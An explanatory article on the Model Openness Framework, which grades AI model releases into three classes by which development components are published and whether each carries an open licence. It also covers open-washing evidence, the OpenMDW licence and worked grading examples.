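# The Model Openness Framework: grading how open an AI model is

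## What is released with an AI model, and why "open" became unclear

The Model Openness Framework grades how open an AI model is by placing it in one of three classes, depending on which parts of its development the producer has published and whether each part carries an open licence. White, Haddad and colleagues proposed it in *The Model Openness Framework* (March 2024) through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source software projects. They complained that producers used the word "open" for releases with very little in common, so people who downloaded a model often could not tell what they had received or what they could lawfully do with it.

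### What goes into a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, starts as an architecture, which is a design, written as code, for a network of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets the values of these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) divides the work before release into two stages. In pre-training, developers collect and prepare a massive body of text and run it through the network to adjust the weights. They save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and end up with a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model with curated pairs of instructions and answers, human judgements of its outputs, and often safety filtering. They test the model on benchmarks at both stages. They usually document some of this in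 a technical report or a "model card", which describes the model's purpose and performance.

Developing an AI model involves datasets, code to clean them, training code, checkpoints and test results. White and colleagues observed that most producers release only the architecture and the final weights.

That is enough for anyone with suitable hardware to run the model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples) or quantise it (compress it to fit a smaller machine). Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) explained the appeal in a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML. Pre-training can take several months on thousands of GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, while adapting a finished model may take just one GPU.

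The weights result from training, and nobody can work back from them to the full dataset or to all the choices the developers made. To train a similar model, another team would need the data, the code that prepared it, and the training code with its settings, as well as the computing power.

An auditor who has only the weights can question the model and study its answers, but cannot check directly whether the training data contained private records, or trace a bias to its source. If benchmark questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill, and the auditor can rarely tell which from the weights alone. White and colleagues add that many producers do not disclose their evaluation data and methods either, so the public has to take the reported results largely on trust.

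Often even the names of the datasets are missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Only 38,542 of them, or 39%, listed a dataset. (And to list a dataset is not to publish it.)

### What an open licence grants

Putting a file online does not give other people the right to use it. Copyright law reserves copying, adapting and distributing a work to its owner, who can grant those rights to others through a licence, with conditions. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) points out that many questions remain about how copyright applies to generative AI. The exact legal force of a licence on model weights is therefore uncertain, but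 a company would still want one before building a product on somebody else's model.

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) uses "open licence" to mean one that allows "unrestricted usage, study, modification, and redistribution for any purpose". Such a licence may not limit who uses the work or for what purpose, but it can carry other conditions. MIT and Apache 2.0, two of the most common software licences, require users to keep the copyright notice and licence text when they pass the work on. "Copyleft" licences typically require people who distribute a modified version to do so on the same or compatible terms.

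"Open source" is the strictest of the labels in use. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains a definition of the term and a list of approved licences. The test is fairly simple for ordinary software, because source code is what developers write and change. An AI model has no single equivalent of source code, and people still disagree about what the term should cover, even though the Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

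"Open-weight" means only that anyone can download the weights, regardless of the licence or what else the producer has held back. "Source-available" means that people can obtain and inspect the material, but the licence restricts use, modification or sharing. A model can be both open-weight and source-available.

Llama, Meta's family of language models, is the usual example. Meta lets people download the weights and has described the models as open source since 2023. But the Llama 2 licence ruled out commercial use in some cases and barred use in fields including controlled substances and critical infrastructure. Duan and colleagues quote a clause in the Llama 3 licence that forbids using "the Llama Materials or any output or results" of them to improve other large language models. Some later versions withhold rights from individuals in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative has objected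 more than once because its definition of open source forbids licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour.

These limits may never affect a hobbyist, but a company has to check each of them before it builds anything. Sometimes it has to check again later, because some model licences restrict commercial use once a product passes a certain number of active users, as Stalnaker and colleagues note.

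A few changed lines in a familiar licence can have the same effect. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) cites some Kimi and Mistral models released under a "Modified MIT License". The modifications make it neither MIT nor open source.

### Open-washing, and the evidence for it

"Open-washing" means presenting something as open when it is not. Michelle Thorne, an internet and climate policy scholar, coined the word in 2009, modelling it on "greenwashing". Her example was a marketing campaign for Berlin whose terms of use contradicted its slogan, "be open. be free. be Berlin". By 2012 the software company Red Hat was accusing VMware and Microsoft of open-washing for marketing cloud products as open when their licences were not. The writer Evgeny Morozov has criticised the term because it leaves openness undefined. He has a point, because the two sides can't settle the accusation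 until they agree on what a truly open release would be.

In AI, White and colleagues apply the word "openwashing" to producers who promote a model as open source but release it under their own restrictive licence. They also describe related practices. Some institutions claimed that their models were open but put restrictive licences on the training data. Other people published fine-tuned models under Apache 2.0 when they had no right to replace the underlying model's restrictive licence. White and colleagues also report that 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence.

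Those two figures date from October 2023, when Osborne, Ding and Kirk collected the data for *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024). (Osborne is also a co-author of the framework.) Hugging Face has grown about eightfold since then, and several groups have made new counts. Stalnaker and colleagues covered 760,460 models, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites their result for licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a snapshot from April 2025. The newest count is RedMonk's, from May 2026.

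| Count | Date of data | Models on Hugging Face | Models without a licence | Datasets without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne and colleagues | October 2023 | 348,181 | 65% | 72% |
| Stalnaker and colleagues | 2024 | 760,460 | 62% | 72% |
| Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | April 2025 | 1,627,519 | about 63% | about 75% |
| RedMonk | May 2026 | about 2.9 million | almost 70% | no figure |

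The April 2025 shares are calculated from the number of models and datasets that Jewitt and colleagues sorted into licence categories. Methods differ slightly between rows, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign of improvement.

These percentages overstate the problem for most users, because most models on Hugging Face are hardly used. In the 2023 data, 71% of models had no downloads, and fewer than 1% accounted for 80% of all downloads. Popular models usually have a licence. Erfan and colleagues found one for 73% of the models in their sample, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found one for 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

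A missing licence is better evidence of neglect than of open-washing, because a person who uploads a model without one has not necessarily claimed anything about it. A permissive label without the required licence text comes closer to open-washing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models and 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0. They found that 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets lacked the licence text that these licences require. They argue that without this text, the licence may not cover reuse, which would then fall under default copyright, where only the author has any rights. Many of these omissions are probably careless too, but the user still bears the risk.

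The complaint about relabelled models also has support. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive as people build new models on old ones, and sometimes depart from the original terms. RedMonk found that over two thirds of the licensed models carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The true share is probably lower, because RedMonk's scan relies on the declared licence and counts a model built on Llama as Apache if it has an Apache label.

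*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that, measured by downloads, restrictive licences with acceptable-use policies (lists of forbidden uses) have been replacing open ones. Still, only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models had such a policy in January 2026.

### From the first paper to specification 1.0

Matt White and Ibrahim Haddad of the Linux Foundation wrote the framework with Cailean Osborne of the University of Oxford, Xiao-Yang Yanglet Liu of Columbia University, and Ahmed Abdelmonsef and Sachin Mathew Varghese of the Generative AI Commons. The Commons is a community within LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after AI projects. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell* traces the idea to discussions with scores of researchers, engineers, ethicists and legal experts. The six writers say openly that they want more producers to release everything under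 open licences.

White and colleagues revised *The Model Openness Framework* several times after March 2024. Version 5, dated 2 October 2024, added the Model Openness Tool, a website that works out a model's class from its components and licences. Version 6, later that month, lists a seventh author, Arnaud Le Hors of IBM. On 17 December 2024, LF AI & Data issued specification 1.0, a condensed set of requirements that refers readers to the paper for the reasons behind them. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

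### Completeness and openness

People had come to use "open" both for how much of a model a producer released and for the terms of the release. In the Model Openness Framework, White and colleagues proposed judging the two separately. Completeness is the extent to which the producer has released the parts of the model's development, and openness concerns the licence on each part.

Suppose one laboratory publishes its model's weights under Apache 2.0 but nothing about its data or training. Another publishes weights, datasets and all its code, but forbids commercial use. People would call both models "open", and critics could accuse both of open-washing for unrelated reasons. In the framework's terms, the first release is open but far from complete, while the second is close to complete but not open. A firm that wants to sell a product can use only the first, though a researcher studying how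 the training data shaped the model would much rather have the second.

In *MOT*, a talk on the tool, Le Hors (2026) calls openness a binary property of a component, which either has an open licence or does not, as is the custom in software. The framework's three classes therefore measure how complete a release is, given that its parts are open. White and colleagues make this point in warning against reading the classes as degrees of openness, which the framework's name somewhat encourages.

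A drawback of the yes-or-no rule is that it treats narrow and broad restrictions alike. OpenRAIL licences, a popular family on Hugging Face, allow free use and modification but prohibit certain harmful applications. RedMonk considers them close in spirit to permissive licences, but the framework classes them as not open, just as it would a licence that banned all commercial use. White and colleagues defend the rule on practical grounds, since adopters would otherwise have to check a different set of restrictions for every model. That argument is much stronger for a company that combines many models than for someone who wants to use one of them for something harmless.

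The meaning of completeness is less settled. White and colleagues use the word to mean the availability of components. Two years later, Le Hors asks that each element also be "thorough, self-contained, and meaningfully usable". A data card with only one vague paragraph would count towards completeness in the first sense but not the second.

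## How components and licences determine a model's class

To grade a release, an evaluator lists everything the producer has published, matches the items to a fixed list of components, and checks each item's licence. LF AI & Data settled on 17 components in specification 1.0. Each is code, data or documentation, and each type has its own usual open licences.

The producer must release code under a licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The preferred licence for most data is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, which the Linux Foundation wrote for sharing datasets. For documents, it is CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a text if they credit its author.

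| Component | Type | First required for | Licences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Code | Class III | OSI-approved |
| Final model parameters (weights) | Data | Class III | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; other open data licences or OSI-approved |
| Technical report (or research paper) | Document | Class III | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| Evaluation results | Document | Class III | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
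| Model card | Document | Class III | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| Data card | Document | Class III | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| Sample model outputs | Data or code | Optional from Class III | None needed; free of restrictions |
| Training, validation and testing code | Code | Class II | OSI-approved |
| Inference code | Code | Class II | OSI-approved |
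| Evaluation code | Code | Class II | OSI-approved |
| Evaluation data | Data | Class II | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 or other open data licences |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Code | Class II | OSI-approved |
| Research paper | Document | Class I | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| Datasets | Data | Class I | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0 preferred; any licence or none |
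| Data preprocessing code | Code | Class I | OSI-approved |
| Intermediate model parameters | Data | Class I | Same as final parameters |
| Model metadata | Data | Optional in Class I | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 or other open data licences |

A data card gives summary statistics about a dataset and describes how the developers collected it and what they intended it for. The technical report must explain the model's performance and use, while the research paper must set out the method and results in detail. Producers do not need a separate file for every component. For instance, they can put the evaluation results in the technical report or the data card in the model card.

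LF AI & Data follows the convention in internet standards of using "must" for absolute requirements and "should" for recommendations that a producer may set aside for good reason. A producer must publish a data card, but details such as the collection process are only recommended, so a vague card seems to meet the requirement.

The framework requires a producer to publish the final "optimizer state", where there is one, along with the final weights. The optimizer state is the data the training algorithm carries from one step to the next, and another team would need it to resume training exactly where the developers stopped. The wording is stricter than common practice and, taken literally, would keep many popular open-weight models out of every class.

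### No averaging

A release qualifies for a class only if it includes every component that the class requires, each under an open licence. Datasets are an exception, discussed below. Class II includes all of Class III's requirements, and Class I includes all of Class II's. White and colleagues tell producers to choose "the highest tier where all required components in the class employ open licenses".

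A class is therefore a guaranteed minimum, which can produce odd results. The laboratory imagined earlier published its weights, data and code but forbade commercial use, so its model gets no class. A model gets Class III if its laboratory publishes only the architecture, the weights and a few documents, all under open licences.

Class III, "Open Model", lets people run, change, share, fine-tune and compress the model, and build products on it. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code and the test data, so outsiders can see how the developers trained the model, rerun the benchmarks to check the published scores, and make the model run faster. Class I, "Open Science", also lets them audit the whole process, experiment with the data, and train a similar model if they can afford the computing power.

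A company that wants to build a chatbot has most of the permissions it needs at Class III. The higher classes mainly add the means to understand and check the model.

A model's class does not measure its quality. White and colleagues leave safety, bias, performance testing, security and provenance out of scope, so a biased or mediocre model can reach Class I. They argue that open data and code at least let outsiders look for such faults.

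### One release, step by step

Suppose a laboratory trains a small language model called Heron. It publishes the architecture under Apache 2.0, the weights under CDLA-Permissive-2.0, and a model card with benchmark results under CC-BY-4.0. Anyone can legally download Heron and sell a product built on it. But Heron does not qualify for any class, because the laboratory has not published a technical report or a data card.

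The laboratory writes both documents and releases them under CC-BY-4.0, so Heron reaches Class III. Users now know something about the data used to train the model, but they have gained no new rights over its weights.

For the next version, the laboratory's lawyers add a clause forbidding military use to the weights' licence. The licence is no longer open, and because Class III requires open weights, Heron no longer qualifies for any class. Releasing more code or data would not change that. The laboratory removes the clause, and Heron returns to Class III.

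The laboratory then publishes Heron's training code under the MIT licence. Heron stays in Class III, because Class II also requires the evaluation code, the evaluation data and the inference code, which runs the finished model. The laboratory releases all of these, along with the software tools it wrote for the project. It only has to give the name and version of any well-known public benchmark it used, but it must publish its own tests in full. Heron then moves up to Class II.

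To reach Class I with its model Heron, the laboratory needs a research paper, the datasets, the code that cleaned them, and checkpoints from key stages of training with the log files. The laboratory kept its old checkpoints, so Heron reaches Class I. If it had deleted them to save disk space, Heron would have stayed in Class II even with all its training data online.

### GPT-J and BLOOM

White and colleagues show how much the licence matters by comparing two models, GPT-J from EleutherAI and BLOOM from BigScience. Both developers are grassroots research initiatives. Both models count as open on the "gradient" of AI release, a scale from closed to open that the researcher Irene Solaiman proposed in 2023.

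White and colleagues call GPT-J open because EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0. They call BLOOM source-available rather than open because BigScience released it under an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts how the model can be used.

This comparison covers only licences, so it does not put GPT-J in a class. EleutherAI would also need to have published the required documents. BigScience could not earn a class for BLOOM by publishing more, because the licence on the weights would still rule it out. Both descriptions of BLOOM can be right, because Solaiman was mostly concerned with who can get access to a model, while White and colleagues want to know what people may do with it afterwards.

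### The dataset exception

Datasets are the only required component that does not need an open licence. LF AI & Data requires producers to provide them "in the public domain, as copyrighted data, or under any form of license", but recommends an open licence.

White and colleagues use the same words in their list of components, but contradict them in their section on limitations, where they write that the framework "requires data to be open using an open license". That sentence is probably left over from another version of their text, apparently an earlier one, which does require an open licence for datasets. The specification and the paper's own licence table both contain the exception, so they are the better guide to the rule.

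LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* is a website that works out a model's class. Its guide treats any component without a licence as not open, and its list of special cases does not mention datasets, so someone who follows the guide could still reach a different class.

The exception makes practical sense because developers train language models on large amounts of text that other people wrote, and they cannot license text they do not own. Without the exception, Class I would probably contain almost no models.

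But the exception means that a model in Class I, the highest class, can include an unlicensed dataset, which gives users the weakest rights. An auditor can inspect the dataset for bias or private records, but a company that wants to copy the data, pass it on or train its own model on it may need permission from the owners or a legal exception in its own country. LF AI & Data lists "reproduction of a similar model" among the uses of Class I, but for some releases this will be technically possible and not clearly lawful.

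Two smaller provisions weaken the requirement further. Producers may link to raw datasets elsewhere on the web if they publish the preprocessing code, but those links can stop working. Producers "should" also document any limits on sharing data because of privacy or sensitivity. That suggests they may withhold some data, but LF AI & Data does not say how much they can withhold before the release loses Class I.

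### Sixteen components or seventeen?

White and colleagues say at the start of their paper that there are 17 components, but later tell producers to match their files to "the 16 components", and their licence table has 16 rows. The numbers differ because the table has one row for model parameters, while the specification lists the final and intermediate parameters separately.

Le Hors also lists 17 components in his slides from May 2026, but he counts the parameters once and adds the configuration file, a machine-readable list of the components in a release with the location and licence of each. The guide to the tool still gives 16. These differences don't change a model's grade, but they could confuse anyone who wants to report that a model has "12 of 17" components.

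The specification is also inconsistent about whether a release must include the configuration file. It uses "should" in one passage and "must" in another, but an appendix resolves the conflict in favour of "should".

Supporting libraries have also changed status. LF AI & Data listed them without qualification among the Class II components in 2024, but Le Hors marks them as optional, as do talk slides posted online by SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre. The difference is small in practice because the specification's detailed text requires only libraries that the producers created.

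### Does one restricted extra spoil the grade?

A model's class is harder to determine when the producer publishes more than the class requires and puts a restrictive licence on the extra part. Suppose Heron is in Class III, which does not require training code, and the laboratory adds its training code under a licence that forbids commercial use. Does Heron stay in Class III?

White and colleagues' instructions support two readings. They tell producers to check the licence of every component present, and add, "If licenses are incompatible, the model cannot be classified." On that reading, Heron would lose its class because of its training code. But in the next step they consider only the components that a class requires. They also tell producers to leave any component with a restrictive or custom licence out of the configuration file, as if it had never been released. Le Hors writes in the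 slides that every component must have an open licence, which could mean every component in the release or only those that count towards the class.

The lenient reading makes more sense. Under the strict one, the laboratory could regain Class III by deleting the training code, which would make less available to everyone. But the lenient reading may mislead users into assuming that they can use everything in a "Class III" release, when they would still have to check the licence on each part. The specification could settle the question by stating that restricted extras neither raise nor lower a grade.

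### Why weights count as data

White and colleagues class a model's weights as data because nobody writes them as code. They ask producers to keep the weights and the architecture in separate files so that each can have a suitable licence.

White and colleagues argue that most permissive software licences do not mention data, or any right to modify and redistribute a model's parameters. Open-data licences cover matters that software licences tend to omit, such as the special rights some countries give database makers. White and colleagues worry that a producer could release a model's parameters under a software licence, wait until many companies depend on them, and then demand royalties by claiming that the licence never covered parameters. They call this a legal grey area that no court has tested.

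The danger may be remote, and the framework's licence table still accepts OSI-approved software licences for weights. GPT-J counts as open because it has one. Read strictly, the specification's general rule calls for "type-appropriate" licences, which would exclude Apache 2.0 for weights. Le Hors resolves the conflict by saying that a component must have an open licence and should have one of the right type. According to the tool's guide, an open licence of the wrong type passes with a warning.

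A lenient rule seems to have been the only practical choice. By RedMonk's count, most licensed models on Hugging Face carry an OSI-approved licence, and a strict rule would have barred many of them from every class.

A producer who follows all the recommendations ends up with at least three licences, one each for code, data and documents. LF AI & Data also requires a licence file and recommends that it contain the full text of every licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues looked for the texts of MIT and Apache 2.0 and found that many producers omit the full text even when they use only one licence.

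### OpenMDW: one licence for the whole release

The framework's creators soon found that its complexity had held back its adoption, as White admitted in November 2024 in *The Model Openness Framework and Why AI Needs a New Open License*. According to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), academic researchers who wanted to use the framework could not work out which licence text belonged in which part of their release, and asked for a single licence that would cover everything.

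The Linux Foundation responded in 2025 with OpenMDW, short for "Open Model, Data and Weights". Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Meta helped develop it, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

OpenMDW, a licence about a page long, lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". These materials are the model and any related data, documents and software that the producer supplies under the licence. The permission covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so it no longer matters much whether weights count as code or data. People who pass the materials on must keep the licence text and existing notices. The licence places no conditions on what users do with the model's outputs.

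Users lose their rights if they sue anyone claiming that the materials infringe a patent, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. In version 1.1, released in May 2026, the Linux Foundation extended this rule to copyright lawsuits. Dolan describes that as the only substantive change.

OpenMDW cannot remove other people's rights in a dataset, because a producer can only grant rights that it has. The licence makes users responsible for clearing those rights. If a laboratory releases scraped news articles under OpenMDW, the newspapers still own their articles.

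Using OpenMDW does not by itself qualify a model for a class. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) explains that the licence applies to whatever the producer distributes and does not require the producer to release every component. If Heron's laboratory released only the model's weights, under OpenMDW, the weights would be open but Heron would have no class.

Specification 1.0 requires an OSI-approved licence for code, including the architecture that every class needs. SPDX's licence registry entry, *OpenMDW 1.0*, lists that version as not OSI-approved, and Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI only on 13 August 2026. Until the OSI approves it, a release with its code solely under OpenMDW fails the specification's test on a literal reading. It is safer to follow the SciLifeLab slides, which recommend OpenMDW for the weights and OSI-approved licences for code,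 although the producer then has to go back to using more than one licence.

Nvidia is the most important adopter so far. On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use version 1.1 for future releases in four model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. Earlier models in those families keep their old licences unless Nvidia relicenses them.

The OpenMDW project's own census, published on 31 August 2026 in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), found 48 groups of model releases from 12 publishers. Nvidia accounted for 30 of the groups. The other 11 publishers include the coding company Poolside and Arcee AI, which moved its entire Trinity family to the licence. In *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, Arcee AI gives the familiar reason that software licences do not clearly cover some parts of a model release.

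Forty-eight is a small number beside the millions of models on Hugging Face, but the comparison is a little unfair because the project grouped related releases together and left out other people's copies and compressed versions, which make up much of the site. The project also checked the licences themselves, because the labels are not always reliable. For example, the page for OpenSeek-Small, a model from the Chinese institute BAAI, has at times named a different licence from OpenMDW, the one in the model's own licence file.

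## How grades are assigned, and what they have shown

Producers grade their own models. White and colleagues set out seven steps for doing so, and the Model Openness Tool automates several of them.

### From inventory to badge

The producer grades the model in the first four steps by listing everything that went into it and working out the highest class the release meets.

The fifth step is to write the configuration file, which White and colleagues call MOF.JSON. It lists the framework version, details of the release, and the components with their licences. The release details include the producer, a contact address, any older model the release builds on, and its class. The producer then declares the class and puts a badge on the model's GitHub or Hugging Face page.

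The file leaves out components without an open licence, so someone who reads only the file can't tell whether the producer kept its training code secret or published it for non-commercial use only. The tool's page for each model separates unreleased components from those released under an invalid licence.

LF AI & Data launched a test version of the tool at a conference in Paris. Users answer 16 questions, one for each component on the tool's list. They can name one licence for the whole release, set defaults for code, data and documents, or give a component its own licence. The tool applies the most specific licence entered. If a user enters MIT for the whole release and ticks the documents without giving them a licence, the tool treats every document as MIT-licensed. The form requires very little information, and users can change their answers and try again.

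To add a model to the public catalogue, a user sends the completed record to the tool's GitHub repository as a "pull request", a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or decline. Anyone can submit a new record or propose a correction to an existing one, so outsiders can grade a model even if its producer has shown no interest.

### Self-declaration and disputes

No central authority verifies a model's class. The maintainers may look at a record before they accept it, but LF AI & Data's guide to the tool doesn't describe anyone checking the record against the actual files.

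People who think a producer has misrepresented a model can file a dispute through the tool or notify the organisation that hosts the project. White and colleagues do not explain who settles a dispute, or whether the producer would lose its badge. They rely on embarrassment to discourage misrepresentations, which they say "will only harm the reputation of the model producer".

That is a weak deterrent to open-washing, since a firm that calls a restricted model "open source" already runs that risk. The framework does make false claims easier to catch, because anyone can check whether the evaluation code is online under Apache 2.0, while a claim like "our model is open" is hard to refute. Someone still has to check, though, and people will mostly check famous models.

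Honest mistakes may be the bigger problem, because many of the producers who leave out the required licence text would probably fill in the form in good faith and get it wrong.

The catalogue contains only models that people chose to submit, so it is a poor guide to how open AI models are in general. Grading a group of models picked for another reason is more informative.

### Grades for 22 models

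Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the framework to grade 22 models in *MultiFinBen*, which introduces a test of financial skills in five languages. They say that the open models mostly fall under Class III, and that only llava-v1.6-vicuna-13b, which answers questions about images, qualifies for Class II. But they also say that few of the models advertised as open meet even Class III.

Peng and colleagues' own table supports the remark and contradicts the summary. It labels 21 of the 22 models "Class III - Open Model - In progress", followed by a percentage. Only llava has qualified for Class III, and it is 80% of the way to Class II. Peng and colleagues seem to have read "in progress" as a pass. That reading would also put GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, in Class III, but they state that it isn't in that class. One of them, Xiao-Yang Liu, also helped write the framework, so the mistake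 is evidently easy to make.

So one model in 22 had earned a class, or one in 20 without the two closed OpenAI models.

The percentages may correctly show how many requirements a producer has met, but they are badly misleading as a measure of openness. Class III has six required components, so 17% presumably means one of the six and 67% means four. GPT-4o has 17%, the same as Google's Gemma 3 models, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 0%, even though anyone can download Gemma and Llama and the public can't download GPT-4o. This is probably because Llama's restrictive licence disqualifies everything Meta released, while OpenAI gets credit for a single document.

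Even llava's grade is doubtful, because the model is built on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. If Llama's licence still applies to the weights, llava does not qualify for any class. Peng and colleagues note that they graded only the fine-tuned portion of another model, finma-7b-full. Grading only that portion can hide the relabelling that White and colleagues complain about.

### DeepSeek-R1

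The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, in January 2025. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the tool, that R1 was a Class III model that month.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) rated DeepSeek's models less favorably, placing them "somewhere in the middle of the pack" in an assessment for the European Open Source AI Index, a public database with funding from the Dutch Research Council. In August 2026, R1 was 66th of 123 entries in a list that appears to run from most to least open.

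The two results are compatible. The index covers 14 dimensions of openness, grouped under availability, documentation and access. R1 does well on weights and ease of access but badly on training data, fine-tuning examples and training code, none of which Class III requires. A company that wants to build on R1 will care more about its class than its index score. Blankvoort and Dingemanse asked whether outsiders could audit the model and test DeepSeek's claims about it, and concluded that they could not.

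They also call DeepSeek's release strategy "highly similar" to Meta's, but the two companies' models get very different grades under the framework because their licences differ.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse may have got that licence wrong. They wrote that the weights came under DeepSeek's own licence, and doubted whether it counted as open source. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that this licence applied to the earlier V2 and V3 models, while the only licence mentioned for R1 seemed to be MIT. DeepSeek's release notes also describe R1 as "now MIT licensed". The correction would affect only one of the index's 14 dimensions, but it could determine whether R1 gets any class in the framework.

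MIT-licensed weights are not enough for Class III, though. This is how R1 fares against the written rule:

| Required for Class III | What DeepSeek published | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Detailed descriptions, and some code for the underlying V3 model | Probably, if the code defines the architecture and has an open licence |
| Final weights | Base and final weights | Yes, but a literal reader would also ask for the optimizer state |
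| Technical report | A report on R1 | Yes, if it has an open licence |
| Evaluation results | Results in the report | Yes, on the same condition |
| Model card | An incomplete card | Yes, because the rule only recommends what it should cover |
| Data card | No separate card | Doubtful |

If DeepSeek's MIT licence covers the whole release, the tool accepts it for the documents too, with a warning. A report published only on a separate website would need its own open licence.

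The main difficulty is the data card, which LF AI & Data's guide lets a producer skip if the model card describes the data. But Blankvoort and Dingemanse found the model card for DeepSeek's R1 only partly complete, and DeepSeek keeps its training data secret. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, even a later disclosure does not fully explain where DeepSeek got the data it used to train R1 from V3.

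A strict reader would therefore refuse Class III. A lenient one could point out that DeepSeek's reports discuss how it filtered its data, that White and colleagues let producers combine documents, and that they only recommend what a data card should contain. Somebody must have recorded a data card as included for the tool to give Class III. If that entry was generous, it matters little to a company that wants to use R1, but more to a user who takes Class III as a sign that DeepSeek has described its data.

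### Bundles, scores and a gradient

A producer must release every component a class requires to qualify for it, so one that lacks a single document gets the same result as one that has released nothing. The class also doesn't show what a producer has released beyond its requirements. If Heron had stayed in Class II because it lacked old checkpoints, a researcher looking for open data only in Class I would have missed its datasets.

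The European index gives credit for partial releases, but strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. BLOOMZ is third in the August 2026 list, although it is built on BLOOM, whose licence keeps BLOOM out of every class. A company lawyer would learn little from that ranking and have to look up the licence score separately. MusGO, a music-model index announced in July 2025, builds on the same approach, so its overall rankings may need the same caution.

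At the "hosted access" level of Solaiman's gradient, people can use a model only through a service that its producer runs. At more open levels, they can download the weights. The gradient is the quickest of the three measures for finding out whether people can run a model on their own machines, but it doesn't cover what the licence allows them to do with the model.

White and colleagues reject a "calculated index" because producers can see from a class which components they still have to release. They have a point, since a producer could raise its average by publishing whatever it least minds releasing, but it cannot reach Class II without publishing its training code.

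But they also write that the tool generates an "openness score" based on how far a model fulfils each criterion. LF AI & Data explains that this score is 1, 2 or 3, with 1 the best, so it is the class number. The contradiction is mostly in the wording. The percentages in Peng and colleagues' table, however, amount to a calculated index, and they put GPT-4o above Llama.

### What users can do with a graded model

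In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) argue that such measures assess the wrong thing. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it allows people to take and the effects it is supposed to have. For example, a licence may let anyone modify a model, but most people can't if the computing power costs too much.

Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that builds a language model for speakers of a minority dialect and publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under open terms. The release could earn Class I, but the speakers may still lack the money or skills to adapt the model, or may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to. They may also depend on the organisation for maintenance, or on a dataset whose owner restricts access to later versions. Paris and Rismani call such cases "failures of openness". They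 borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people in it. They want evaluators to consider who will use a model and under what conditions.

White and colleagues could answer that a class covers only what a producer controls and an outsider can check. If it also depended on the user's circumstances, the same files would earn one class at a rich university and another at a village school. The class would also change with the price of chips. This seems to me a sound defence of a label, but it does not fit every description of the framework.

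Le Hors defines a complete component as one that people can use "without requiring additional context or resources". No large language model meets that standard, because running one takes expensive hardware.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what users care about. It analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Some members were purists about openness but disagreed about what it required. One camp wanted the data and code needed to rebuild a model, while another thought open inference code was enough because users could supply their own weights.

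The pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights. Others said they were unlikely to earn anywhere near the commercial limits in restrictive licences. Members valued privacy, reliability and low running costs. One calculated that a job would cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. They complained that installation was difficult and that new software broke older model files.

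A model's class predicts little of this. The forum is named after Llama, which doesn't qualify for any class because of its licence, and a Class I model could still be very hard to install. Lee and colleagues recommend that producers make new models work with the community's software as soon as they are released, but no class requires this.

The framework is more useful to the forum's members once they start a business. Many sold customised models or installations to companies, which need to know what the licence permits. The study also covers only one forum of enthusiasts and ends in January 2025, so it provides little evidence about companies with legal departments.

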